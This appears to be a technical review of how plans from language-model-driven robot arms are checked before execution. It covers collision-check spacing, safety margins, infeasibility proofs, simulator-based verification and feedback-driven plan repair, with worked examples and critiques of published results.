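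Planning a collision-free motion now takes milliseconds. With a 3 kg load, cuRoboV2-Fast took an average of 4.4 ms to plan a complete motion on a high-end desktop graphics card and 26 ms on a small computer built for robots. Each round of optimisation evaluates 972 configurations, and its collision tests take about 0.014 ms. The search for a rough route took 0.3 ms. Another planner, VAMP, found rough routes in under 0.06 ms on an ordinary processor. *VAMP-MR* (2026), which extends VAMP to several arms, attributes this speed to processor instructions that can work on eight numbers at once, which let the program test several configurations in parallel without sending data to a graphics card.

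Skipping motion checks would save little time. On a real arm that cleared a table and emptied a bin, planning took 0.06 seconds of an average 5.93-second cycle, including failed attempts and retries. The language model is far slower. When GPT-6 Astra controlled Ge and colleagues' simulated robot through their tools, an average episode included 188 seconds outside robot and observation commands, including the model's own computing time.

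### What happens between the test points

A planner usually checks a path for collisions only at separate points. MoveIt's *OMPL Planner*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source package, describes the setting for their spacing. At a value of 0.01, the software treats any movement shorter than a hundredth of the configuration space as collision-free if both of its ends are. Closer spacing catches small or narrow objects that wide spacing misses, but it slows planning.

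The size of the gap is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose the program tests a path every d cm. A moving part that is w cm wide along the direction of motion crosses an obstacle t cm thick. The two overlap while the part travels w + t cm. If the test points fall at random relative to the obstacle, then:

chance of a miss = max(0, 1 − (w + t) ÷ d)

For a finger 2 cm wide, a board 1 cm thick and tests every 5 cm, the chance of missing the collision is 1 − (2 + 1)/5, or 40%. At a spacing of 3 cm or less, it falls to zero. The formula assumes that the finger goes straight through the board. If the finger only clips a corner, the overlap is shorter and a miss is more likely.

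Programs often set the spacing between collision tests in joint angles, which hides how far the robot moves between tests. Sundaralingam and colleagues' rough routes allow up to 0.03 radians per joint between tests. A hand 80 cm from a turning joint can therefore move 2.4 cm between tests, and farther if several joints turn the same way. The team uses these routes only as starting points and checks the finished motion again.

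Assuming random placement is also optimistic when an optimiser chooses the path. *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle and a thin wall. The optimiser minimised control effort and had to avoid collisions only at separate points in time, so it returned a path straight through the wall, with test points on either side. This can happen even if the optimiser starts from a path around the obstacle. With a thicker obstacle, the optimised path cut the corner instead.

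Continuous collision checking also covers the movement between test points. One method builds a shape that encloses everything the moving part sweeps through and tests that shape for overlap with obstacles. Another compares the robot's clearance at two neighboring test points with how far its parts travel between them. If the robot has 3 cm of clearance at each point and no part travels more than 5 cm in between, every part stays within 2.5 cm of the nearer tested position and cannot reach an obstacle. If a part travels further than the two clearances combined, the program tests a point in the middle and repeats the calculation for each half.

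Testing more points along a motion is a poor substitute for checking the whole motion continuously. *Continuous Collision Detection for a Robotic Arm* (2019) compared the two methods on an arm that hangs from cables. With a test every 0.001 seconds of motion, the point-by-point method took longer than the continuous one and still missed collisions. The continuous method missed none, but it raised some false alarms because its distance bounds are conservative.

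OMPL, the planning library that MoveIt uses, now documents a continuous motion validator, so the MoveIt tutorial is out of date where it says that no continuous checking is available. Someone auditing a robot would need to find out which validator it uses and, if that validator tests separate points along the motion, how far apart those points are at the robot's hand.

### How much room to leave

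Continuous checking covers the whole path, but it can still miss a collision if the scene model is wrong. Engineers allow for errors in the model by rejecting any path that comes closer to an obstacle than a set distance, called the safety margin.

Suppose the margin is 2 cm and the path passes 2 cm from the kettle's modelled position. The error in that position, measured towards the path, is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. The arm hits the kettle if the error exceeds 2 cm, or 1.33 standard deviations, which happens about 9% of the time.

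Cutting the risk to 1% would take a margin of 3.5 cm, but the checker would then reject some movements that might well have succeeded. For example, a mug 10 cm wide fits through a 15 cm opening with a 2 cm margin on each side, but not with a 3.5 cm margin.

The calculation also understates the errors. A badly calibrated camera shifts every object's measured position in the same direction, and a constant shift of 1 cm towards the path raises the 9% to about 25%. Hong and colleagues calibrated their camera's angle to within one to two degrees, and an error of two degrees shifts the measured position of an object 80 cm away by 2.8 cm. They also found that large pose errors were not rare, especially in clutter and when one object partly hid another. A normal curve fitted to the typical errors would understate how often large ones occur.

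### When the planner finds no path

Sampling-based planners are probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. When no path exists, the planner keeps sampling until its time runs out. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) concludes that a timeout does not prove that no path exists.

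When a planner times out even though a path exists, the usual cause is a narrow opening. Suppose every path to the shelf goes through a region so small that a random sample has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in it. After 20,000 samples, there is still an 82% chance that the planner has missed the region, but after a million it will almost certainly have found it.

In Sundaralingam and colleagues' benchmark, their search found a rough route for 98.68% of 2,575 problems and failed on the other 34. VAMP, another planner, solved 99.22% of the same problems, or 14 more. So at least 14 of the 34 problems had a route that the first planner did not find.

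An infeasibility proof shows that no collision-free path exists. One way to prove this is to find a closed surface made entirely of colliding configurations that separates the start from the goal, since every path between them must cross it. To look for such a surface, Rath and colleagues' program draws a straight line from start to goal through configuration space and finds where the line enters and leaves the ruled-out regions. From those points it traces the regions' boundaries. It then sends one ray out from the start and another from the goal, and counts how often each crosses a traced boundary. An odd count means that the configuration is inside the boundary, so the program can tell whether the start and goal are on different sides.

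The proof also identifies the obstacles that form the barrier. For the mug, the report could identify the kettle. This is far more useful to a planner deciding what to move than a timeout, which shows only that the search failed. Removing the identified obstacles and repeating the analysis eventually opens a path, though it may move more objects than necessary.

These proofs still take too much time and memory for most arms. Rath and colleagues' program took 2.6 to 6.8 seconds for robots with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for robots with five. It ran out of memory with six joints, and common research arms have six or seven. An earlier method that learns the separating surface was slower, taking 31 to 80 seconds for four joints and 253 to 495 seconds for five.

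"Proof" is also a strong word for this result, which depends on how finely the program traces the boundary. In a test with a coarse setting, the program closed off a real but narrow opening and reported a feasible problem as infeasible. The researchers also had trouble finding a reference answer to check against. They treated a test problem as infeasible if a sampling-based planner had failed to solve it in 30 minutes, so some of those problems may have been feasible but needed more time.

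For an ordinary arm, "no path found" usually means that this planner found none in the time allowed. If the log recorded this separately from "the target is beyond the arm's full length", engineers could tell which rejections are worth retrying.

### A kitchen robot with checks at every stage

Hong and colleagues' system checks format, reach and collision before a six-joint UFactory 850 arm carries out a language model's plan. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives a text list of objects and never handles poses or paths. For a pouring request, it decides whether anything needs pouring and which containers to pour from and into. The arm then follows a fixed sequence of pick, move, pour and place. Before the arm moves, the software replays the complete motion in the scene model and confirms that it is continuous, reachable and free of collisions. If the replay fails, the language model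 gets a structured error such as "TargetUnreachable". The arm also returns to a known safe pose between risky stages.

The researchers ran four pouring tasks ten times each, using two alternative controllers and two versions of their own system that each lacked one feature.

| Task | Full system | Hand-written script | Language model without the fixed sequence | No return to safe pose | No retries |
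|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour from one container | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several source containers | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Water, beans and solids | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Cluttered combined task | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The script's lead on the easiest task comes from a single trial. Retries made the largest difference, raising successes from 10 to 29 out of 40. Hong and colleagues explain that many failures were temporary. Inverse kinematics failed for one grasp, or the planner found too little clearance, and another candidate then worked. The first rejection was often correct for that particular grasp, but a system that treated it as final would have given up on many feasible requests.

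None of the versions ran without collision checking, so the experiment does not measure how many collisions the checks prevented. The checks missed one collision in a separate test, in which the robot moved fruit into a bowl and succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the failed trial, the fruit lay near the edge of the camera's view and the software misjudged its pose. The arm hit something on its way to the grasp, although the path was clear in the software's model of the scene.

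### Robot agents whose commands can be refused

Other recent systems give the language model more freedom and put the limits in the software that drives the arm. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' system, a coding agent writes its own control programs and can command individual joints, but it cannot change the robot's drivers or controllers. On the real robots, this lower-level software checks each command against the limits of the workspace and joints and for collisions between parts of the robot. On a wheeled robot with two arms, it also checks the load on the joints. The software rejects any command that would break a limit before the robot moves, and reports which limit it was so the agent can try something else.

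The agent can also test a motion before the robot makes it. On the wheeled robot, a dry run shows whether the controller would accept a command, and the manufacturer's software can compute the collisions, joint loads and centre of mass for any posture. Neither of the two real robots came with a motion planner, so the agent built long movements from short, checked ones.

Ge and colleagues' tools work at a coarser level. One call might cover a whole pick-and-place, and the tool plans every stage before the robot moves. If a stage has no feasible motion, the tool rejects the call and reports which stage failed and why. In their simulated tests, rejected calls did not count toward the robot's step limit, so the agent could freely try other targets.

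A refusal rule covers only what is included in the model it checks against. On Ge and colleagues' real robot, the checks cover the two arms and the table, but not a kettle standing on it. Where Huang, Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots had a motion planner, it accounted for the robot and fixed structures but not the objects in the task, so the agent had to find and avoid those using its own perception code. On the wheeled robot, the agent discovered one gap in the checks when it hit a cabinet, and it then added a check for enough clear space before every turn of the base. The new check was useful, but the agent had written it and could presumably change it, unlike the limits in the lower layer.

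### Hidden space, people, soft objects and contact

A depth camera measures only the surfaces that face it. Its data don't show whether the space behind a kettle is free or occupied, so the engineer has to choose how the checker treats that space. Treating it as free risks a collision, but treating it as occupied can make the inside of every cupboard unreachable. One test is to copy the scene, fill the hidden region with a box and check the path again. PickNik's documentation describes how to work on such a copy without changing the live scene. If the path fails only in the copy, it crosses space the camera hasn't seen, and the robot should look from another angle before moving.

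A collision check made before a motion covers only the scene at that moment, and people may move while the arm does. In Sundaralingam and colleagues' real cycles, the arm was in motion for an average of 3.75 seconds, long enough for a person walking at normal speed to cover about 5 metres. *G-MAPP* (2026) runs perception and planning together on a graphics card so that the robot can react to new obstacles during the movement. Its planner ran up to five times faster on the graphics card than on an ordinary processor, and in physical tests a seven-joint arm avoided collisions. Fast replanning still depends on the camera detecting the person in time, which is one reason robots near people also need separate safety stops.

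Soft objects don't fit the usual shapes. Ge and colleagues' pick-and-place tool at first rejected every attempt to pick up a shirt because it treated the shirt as one large rigid object. A programming agent, guided by one of the researchers, revised the tool seven times, adding a way to pinch fabric and a local measure of its thickness. With the revised tool, a person choosing where to pinch folded the shirt in four of five simulated attempts. Language models choosing their own points succeeded in 5 of 40, often failing because they picked the tip of a sleeve and the fingers closed on nothing. Liquids pose a similar problem. Hong and colleagues' checks cover whether the arm can tilt the cup, but not where the water goes.

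The last difficulty is that the place command requires contact. A mug standing on a shelf has zero clearance, so a strict collision checker would reject every successful placement. Planning software keeps a list of pairs that may touch, such as the fingers and the mug, or the mug and the shelf. Each permission should be narrow and last only for the stage that needs it. An example in PickNik's documentation allows contact between "manipulator" and "table". In that software, a group's name covers all of its links, so if "manipulator" is the whole arm, the rule also allows plans in which the elbow passes through the table.

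Allowing a contact also turns off the collision check for it, which was the only test that applied. Geometry does not show how hard the mug will land, so the robot has to rely on force sensing instead. One of Huang, Zhang and colleagues' tasks was to push pegs into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance, far below any workable safety margin, and their agent used force readings to correct its position during such insertions. Sundaralingam and colleagues, whose planner now takes 1% of the cycle, say the main remaining bottleneck is reliable grasping and contact with objects.

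## Check the whole sequence of actions before starting

Suppose a robot has to put a blue box on a rack. The box is too far away to grasp, but a hook is within reach. The robot can pick up the hook, pull the box closer, put the hook down, pick up the box and place it on the rack. Many ways of grasping the hook would pass the reach and collision checks. But if the hand closes too near the hook's bend, the hook won't extend far enough to catch the box, so the first step makes the second fail.

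*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) uses a task like this to explain why a planner has to consider its steps together. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that the choice of grasp matters in ordinary carrying too. In the mug example, the robot may lift the mug easily by grasping it from above, but its hand may then not fit beneath the next shelf up.

### Scoring one skill at a time

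SayCan multiplies the language model's score for a skill by a learned estimate of whether the skill will work now. Ahn and colleagues trained the estimator with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so its output approximates the probability of success. Across 101 kitchen tasks, adding these estimates nearly doubled performance.

The estimate for picking up the hook covers only the pick-up itself, which scores high because the hook is in view and easy to lift. The program hasn't planned the pull yet, so it doesn't favour a grasp that suits pulling. Once the robot holds the hook, the program scores every skill again, and the pull scores low if the grasp is bad. The robot can put the hook down and pick it up again, but nothing leads it to choose a different grasp.

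### Scoring the sequence as a whole

Lin, Agia and colleagues instead look for a sequence that both fits the instruction and works from start to finish. They split that joint probability in two:

p(sequence fits and every step succeeds) = p(sequence fits the instruction) × p(every step succeeds)

The language model supplies the left-hand factor. The right-hand factor depends on the starting scene and on each step's parameters, such as where to grasp the hook or how far to pull. One failed step ruins the plan, so the program multiplies the steps' success estimates:

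p(every step succeeds) ≈ Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Qₙ(sₙ, aₙ)

Qₜ is the learned success estimate for the skill in step t, aₜ is that step's parameters, and sₜ is the state of the scene just before it. The robot observes only s₁. A second learned model predicts s₂ from s₁ and a₁, then s₃ from s₂ and a₂, and so on. The position of the hook in the hand is part of s₂, so a bad grasp in step 1 lowers the estimate for step 2.

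Suppose grasping a hook near the bend lifts it 99% of the time, but the pull that follows succeeds only 10% of the time. Grasping it at the far end lifts it 90% of the time, and the pull then succeeds 85% of the time. If the remaining steps succeed 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 8% of the time with the grasp near the bend and 61% with the grasp at the far end. A program that considers only the first step would choose the grasp near the bend.

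To find good parameters, the program draws 10,000 sets of values for the whole sequence, keeps the ten with the highest products, centres the next draw on them, and repeats this for ten rounds. A search that large can also find values whose estimates are wrongly high. Lin, Agia and colleagues found that estimates were sometimes far too high for steps unlike any in the training data, such as picking up the table, so they trained eight estimators per skill and rejected any step for which the eight estimates differed too much.

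A plan with a high score can still fail. In simulation, picking succeeded 99% of the time, placing 90% and pulling 86%. If failures were independent, the five-step hook plan would succeed about 68% of the time before its parameters are tuned.

The plan must also do what the user asked. If the instruction is to move all the dishes to the sink and there are two dishes, a plan that moves only one can still score well on both factors. So the language model first turns the instruction into conditions such as "red box on rack", and the program accepts a plan only if a predicted state meets them. This raised success by 10% compared with letting the language model decide when to stop.

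### Whole plans or one step at a time

The language model can write complete plans for the program to test, or the program can build a plan one skill at a time. Text2Motion combines the two methods.

To plan a whole task, the language model writes five action sequences in a single query. The program optimises the parameters of each and keeps the one with the highest product among those that reach the goal. This fails when the text doesn't include the physical facts that make a task difficult. For example, "Put one box on the rack" doesn't state that the boxes are out of reach, and the scene description lists only which objects are on, under or in something, so the language model often omits the hook. On the three tasks of this kind, the whole-plan method found no acceptable plan 80% of the time. It succeeded in 10% of runs on one task and in none on the other two.

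In the step-by-step search, the language model proposes five next skills, and the program scores each one in the predicted state and adds the best one to the plan. It then optimises the parameters of the whole sequence so far, so adding the pull can change the grasp already planned for the hook. The search found a plan more than 90% of the time on the same three tasks and succeeded in 40–60% of runs. Its weakness is that it produces only one plan. On two of the other tasks, where a workable sequence was easier to guess from the text, choosing among five whole plans did slightly better.

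The combined method first prompts the language model for whole plans. If none passes the check, it uses search to add one skill, then prompts the model for whole plans again from the predicted state. On the tasks with unreachable boxes, nearly all its successful plans used both whole-plan generation and search.

### What 82% against 13% measures

Lin, Agia and colleagues report 82% success for Text2Motion and 13% for their own versions of two earlier methods, SayCan and Inner Monologue, which used the same skills. They ran six simulated tabletop tasks with ten random arrangements each, so these figures correspond to about 49 and 8 successes in 60 runs.

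The team designed the tasks around the weakness of those methods. Most tasks needed at least six steps, with early choices affecting later ones, and half needed the hook, though the instructions didn't mention it. On the first two tasks, the earlier methods completed 50–80% of the subgoals but finished no more than 20% of the runs, because they made progress until an early choice blocked them. The 69-point gap is good evidence that such tasks require looking ahead, but it would probably be much smaller on typical kitchen errands.

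Text2Motion also assumes that a perception system has found every relevant object and its pose. The simulator gave exact poses. On a physical arm, the team estimated them with a depth camera and hand-adjusted colour thresholds, and published demonstrations but no success rate. An error of 3 cm in the box's position would affect every later prediction, and it could not be detected from the product of the predicted success probabilities.

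### Updating a scene graph after each action

Some dependencies between steps can be checked without coordinates. A robot can't usually move a plate while an apple is on it, and a scene graph that includes "apple, on, plate" is enough to detect that. *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to make one graph from an image of the starting scene and another for the goal. It treats each action as an edit to the starting graph. Before moving the plate to the shelf, the program checks that the plate exists and that nothing rests on it. It then deletes "plate, on, table", adds "plate, on, shelf", and checks the next action against the edited graph. The plan succeeds if the final graph matches the goal graph.

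The edits take almost no time, and each rejection identifies a broken rule. But the rules can be too strict. A ban on moving anything that supports another object would also stop a robot from carrying a tray of cups.

With GPT-4 as the planner, checking raised success from 35% to 65% on stacking blocks and from 67% to 86% on copying a block arrangement from a photograph. Success rose only from 50% to 55% in kitchen scenes, and it fell from 73% to 65% on language instructions. Ekpo and colleagues attribute most failures to errors in the graphs. The VLM produced a fully correct graph for every block scene but for only 65% of kitchen scenes, and when they supplied correct graphs, nearly every plan succeeded.

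These success rates come from tests that edited graphs without moving a robot arm. A plan that put a large pan on a small, crowded shelf would count as a success because the graph's "on" relation doesn't record whether the pan fits. Qin and colleagues describe two related systems. SayPlan selects the relevant part of a large 3D scene graph and revises its plan with feedback from a graph simulator. GAVEL uses a graph to check and repair plans.

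### Testing sampled numbers in a simulator

A physics simulator can test whether the pan fits, but it needs exact positions. Language models are poor at choosing these, so in *Trust the PRoC3S*, Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) have the model write a short program that leaves some numbers open and gives a range for each. For example, to put a green block in a bowl, the program picks up the block and sets it down at the bowl's centre plus an offset (dx, dy), with each value between −4 and 4 cm. This leaves two numbers to find instead of the six coordinates that the two commands need.

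The software then draws random values and runs the whole plan in the simulator. It rejects a draw in any of these cases:

- inverse kinematics can't bring the hand to the target
- the gripper hits something it shouldn't touch
- the grasp doesn't hold the object
- the object moves noticeably after the gripper opens.

The last test matters because a placement that looks fine can fail when the robot lets go. *Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement* (2026) notes that a placement with a collision-free final position can still fail along the path or after release, so it trains its ranking model on the results of full motion planning and simulated execution.

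The first sample that passes every test becomes the plan. If 1,000 samples fail (10,000 for drawing tasks), the language model receives a report of the most common violations and writes a new program.

PRoC3S succeeded 73% of the time across ten simulated tasks with ten runs each. It succeeded 46% of the time without the failure reports, and a language model that wrote the numbers itself and had no simulator succeeded 22% of the time. The search can be slow, taking 12 minutes on average to plan how to pack three household objects into a small area.

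The simulator checks the physical constraints but not the goal. The language model is prompted to write a program that achieves the goal whatever values the open numbers take, but nothing tests whether the program does. If the model misinterprets "in a line", the simulator can pass a plan that builds the wrong arrangement.

### Reading the plan as text

A much cheaper check gives the plan to a language model and asks it to find mistakes. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, first have a model translate the instruction into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. For making tea, it produces:

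F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". This formula doesn't specify an order, so it would still be true if the robot served the tea before heating the water. The model then reads each action alongside its neighbours and keeps it, moves it, deletes it, or inserts a missing step before it.

Checking with Claude reduced ordering errors from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan on household plans written by a small language model. Missing actions barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. Removing the temporal logic raised ordering errors only to 9.8, so most of the reduction came from Claude's own reading of the plans. The ordering score compares each plan with a reference position by position, so one missing step near the start can make every later step count as an error.

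VerifyLLM does not check geometry. The step "Pick up the hook" is worded the same whether the robot grips the hook at the bend or at the far end, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell the two grasps apart.

### Predicting outcomes with a learned model

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) replaces the physics simulator with a model that has learned to predict what a scene will look like after an action. A VLM, GPT-4o, proposes three plans. For each plan, the learned model predicts the camera image's features after every step. These features are lists of numbers that summarise each patch of the image. A second learned model, the critic, estimates whether each predicted state could plausibly follow the one before and how likely the final state is to meet the goal. If no plan passes, the VLM can try again up to twice. If there is still no passing plan, the robot runs the best one anyway.

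The training data came from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace. The twin contains blocks but no arm. A block moves to its new position with some random error and then settles. The model can therefore predict that an action will put a red block on the wrong side of a blue one, but it can't learn from this data whether the arm can reach either block.

The five systems in this section differ in what they test:

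| System | How it predicts the next state | Tests reach and collision? | Tests the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Motion | Learned model of object positions | Yes, through learned success estimates | Yes |
| VeriGraph | Edits to a scene graph | No | Yes |
| PRoC3S | Physics simulator | Yes | No |
| Verify2Act | Learned model of image features | No | Yes |
| VerifyLLM | No prediction | No | Only by reading the text |

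### How much of Verify2Act's gain comes from verification

Eze and Crick tested four methods on a small, low-cost arm with four coloured blocks. They ran each method ten times on each of six tasks, with the same VLM and skills throughout. One comparison method predicted outcomes by generating images, and another used an earlier learned model called RLA-WM.

| Method | Task success | Planning failures | Execution failures | Steps that succeeded | Time per planning call |
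|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 53.3% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 69.2% | 3.4 s |
| Image generation | 46.7% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 61.5% | 30.0 s |
| RLA-WM | 61.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 73.0% | 28.4 s |
| Verify2Act | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 82.5% | 24.0 s |

Verify2Act completed 50 of its 60 runs, 18 more than the VLM alone, but correcting wrong plans accounts for roughly 2 of those extra successes, and at most 4. The VLM alone planned incorrectly in only four runs, and it completed 32 of the other 56, or 57%. At that rate, 60 correct plans would have produced about 34 successes.

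The rest came from steps that worked more often, although every method used the same skills. The share of successful steps ranged from 61.5% to 82.5%, and it varied even between methods whose plans were equally good. Image generation and the VLM alone both executed correct plans 93.3% of the time, but their step success rates differed by almost 8 percentage points.

Verification could have helped by choosing easier plans, such as those with fewer moves or more room around the target, but Eze and Crick do not test this. Conditions may also have differed between methods, since a cheap arm can drift out of calibration and a person judged each result. Chance probably explains some of the variation too. On "left of" tasks, Verify2Act succeeded nine times in ten and the VLM alone six times, while on the similar "right of" tasks both succeeded eight times. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole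 gap, though. An experimenter could separate these causes by running identical plans under each method's name, in random order, with a judge who didn't know which was which.

The fall in planning failures is less certain than the gain in task success. If the two methods were equally likely to fail at planning, a gap as large as four failures in 60 runs against none in 60 would occur about 12% of the time. The table also has an error, since the outcomes for the VLM alone add up to 103.3%, or 62 outcomes in 60 runs.

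A test without the arm gives better evidence for the learned model. Eze and Crick had each model rank the possible plans for 42 real scenes. Verify2Act ranked a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes from the raw camera image, and in 97.6% when software first redrew the scene in the twin's style. Random choice would be correct in about 6%. The correct answers came from simulating each plan, so the test measures agreement with a simulator, but it does show that the model can tell good plans from bad ones.

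A verifier can help more when the planner makes more mistakes. On a cluttered nut-assembly task in simulation, Verify2Act succeeded in 58% of episodes and the VLM alone in 17%. Some of that gain came from extra attempts, because Verify2Act replanned about ten times per episode and the VLM alone never replanned. Of the plans that Verify2Act's critic accepted, only 61.8% succeeded.

On the robot, planning took 24 seconds per call, compared with 3.4 seconds for the VLM alone, and an average episode took 109 seconds instead of 81. If a planner is already right 93% of the time and a mistake only misplaces one block, trying again might take less time than checking every plan. The extra 20 seconds per call are easier to justify when a wrong plan could break something.

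### Running generated programs in a factory simulator

Engineers already use detailed simulators to test programs for industrial robots before loading them onto a machine. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to one of these simulators, ABB's RobotStudio. The model writes a program in RAPID, ABB's robot programming language, guided by excerpts from the manual and 106 working examples. Software checks the program's structure, and a second check compares its text with the request. RobotStudio then runs the program on a virtual copy of the robot's controller and returns error logs, joint angles, signals and object positions.

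In one case, a suction tool moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program set the release height 40 mm above the top of a 100 mm box, and the model reused that setting for a 200 mm box. The program passed the structural check because the code was valid and the arm could reach every target. The text check did not model the suction tool's geometry. In the simulator, the tool ended up 60 mm below the top of the taller box and did not release it. The correction raised the release height by 100 mm.

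In another case, a failure built up over a sequence of actions. The robot had to stack 14 tall boxes in a pyramid. Two programs failed because some targets were out of reach. The third placed six boxes before the controller stopped because a wrist joint had gone out of range. Over repeated cycles, the arm had settled into joint positions that led to this failure. Sending the arm to a neutral pose between boxes fixed the problem, and the robot placed all 14. Checking each placement from a fresh starting pose could easily have missed the problem.

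Zhou, Chen and colleagues present these as case studies from a single simulated cell. People built the cell, defined its tools and signals, and confirmed the final results. The study tested the corrected programs only in simulation, so it doesn't show how they would behave on a factory floor.

The release-height case also shows that a simulator can reveal a real fault but get its consequences wrong. A physical tool can't sit inside a box, so a real robot that held the taller box by its top and followed the same program would try to push the bottom of the box 60 mm into the pallet.

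### The gap between simulation and reality

PRoC3S gives a rough idea of how often a plan passes simulation and then fails. Curtis and colleagues ran it 20 times on a real arm, and 14 runs succeeded. In one of the six failures, the search timed out without finding a plan. The other five runs used plans that had passed every simulated test, but three failed at a grasp, one made the robot hit itself, and one made it hit an object. So 5 of 19 accepted plans (26%) failed, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%. The robot followed each plan without correcting it along the way, so small errors could grow.

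Newer simulators match reality better, at least for comparing robot controllers. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five controllers, including a language-model agent that writes code, in a simulated copy of a tabletop and on the real arm. The controllers ranked in the same order in both, but their success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. In *DREAM* (2026), the rankings also matched, but simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real ones. Engineers therefore can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a standard amount.

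Precise tasks are harder to simulate. *MANIGUARD* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) both measured the correlation between simulated and real results, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. In *X2Real*, the correlation for success rates was 0.96 on general handling tasks but fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three precision tasks. *MANIGUARD* compared three controllers under 12 matched conditions, with 30 runs per condition in simulation and 30 on a real arm. The correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, appeared in simulation and on the real arm, but the simulator did not predict how often they would happen. Anyone using a simulator as a safety check would need to measure violations on the real robot too.

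These studies compare averages over many runs, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that a simulator can reliably check one plan in one scene. Suppose plans succeed 80% of the time both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator is an excellent checker if the same plans fail in both, but if the failures are unrelated, a plan that passes in simulation still has an 80% chance of working, the same as before the check. Engineers would have to run some rejected plans as well as accepted ones, where that is safe, and record each plan's result in simulation and on the robot to tell these cases apart.

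Rebuilding the simulation from the current scene should make individual checks more reliable. *Robot-GST* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the workspace at true scale from several camera views, with one version for realistic images and another for simulating collisions and contact. The robot carries out a motion only if, in simulation, it is executable, avoids collisions and reaches the goal. The reconstruction reduces errors in the layout, but cameras don't measure an object's weight or how slippery it is.

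Engineers can allow for unknown weights, friction and small shifts in position by running the same plan many times with different values for each. If a plan passes 60 varied runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 5%, but only for the variations the engineers included.

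## Turn a rejection into a better plan

If the checker reports only that a plan failed, the language-model planner may write much the same plan again. Most systems therefore add the checker's reasons to the prompt and have the model revise the plan, as PRoC3S does with its reports of common violations. How much a reason helps depends on what it contains and whether the planner then changes the faulty step.

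### One repair loop, step by step

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM3*, built a repair loop for a simulated arm that packs boxes into a basket. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, has two actions. "Pick" takes the name of a box, and "place" takes a name, two coordinates and a rotation. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives the starting scene and a record of earlier failed plans, which is empty at first. It writes an explanation of the last failure, then a complete list of actions with coordinates.
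2. A motion planner looks for a collision-free path for the first action.
3. If it finds one, the program updates its simulated scene as though the robot had moved, and tests the next action there.
4. If it finds none, the test stops, and the remaining actions go untested.
5. If every action passes, the program checks whether the boxes are in the basket.
6. If the plan failed at either stage, the program adds the results to the record and returns to step 1. An attempt that needs more than 20 calls to the language model counts as a failure.

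Before each new plan, the program has to return its simulated scene to the starting arrangement and empty its list of accepted actions, steps that the published pseudocode leaves out. Otherwise it would test the second plan with some boxes already packed.

A motion planner normally reports only whether it found a path. To find the reason for a failure, Wang and colleagues separately test the arm's final position for each action. The test returns one of three messages: the position collides with a named object, it has no feasible inverse kinematics solution, or it is collision-free and reachable. If the final position is fine but something blocks the way there, none of these messages explains the failure.

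The following example is invented but uses these messages. Two boxes are each 10 cm wide, and the basket is 24 cm wide with room for one row. Positions are in centimetres from the middle of the basket.

| Plan | Red box | Blue box | Message about the blue box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | In collision with red box |
| Second | 0 | 10 | In collision with basket |
| Third | −6 | 6 | Collision-free and reachable |

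The second plan follows the message literally, moving the blue box away from the red one and into the basket's wall. The red box is in the middle and leaves only 7 cm free on each side, so no position for the blue box works. The third plan succeeds because it moves the red box, which had passed its own check both times.

### How much the feedback helped

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of revising a plan. In one, the model writes a new plan from scratch. In the other, called backtracking, it keeps the part that worked and continues from there. They ran each version ten times per condition, with and without the messages.

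| Condition | From scratch, without → with feedback | Backtracking, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Medium | 60% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| Hard | 50% → 70% | 40% → 60% |
| Medium basket, partly out of reach | 30% → 70% | 30% → 80% |
| Large basket, partly out of reach | 40% → 60% | 30% → 50% |

The original table has a sixth condition, "small basket", whose figures all match those for "hard". Both appear to use the largest set of boxes in the same basket, so they count as one here. Each cell covers ten attempts, so a single attempt changes a result by ten percentage points, and the totals are more reliable than any one row. Feedback raised successes from 28 to 40 out of 50 when the model planned from scratch, and from 29 to 39 when it backtracked.

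The versions without feedback also got to retry. Wang and colleagues describe the from-scratch version as planning only once, but it averaged between 2.4 and 16.2 calls to the language model, depending on the condition. The experiment therefore compares retrying with and without reasons for the rejection, which is the right comparison for judging the feedback messages.

Feedback reduced the number of language-model calls in all ten comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that it reduced motion-planner calls too, but their table shows an increase in four of the ten. This is probably because better plans get further before they fail, so the program tests more of their actions. The extra motion checks add little time, since each now takes milliseconds, while a language-model call takes seconds.

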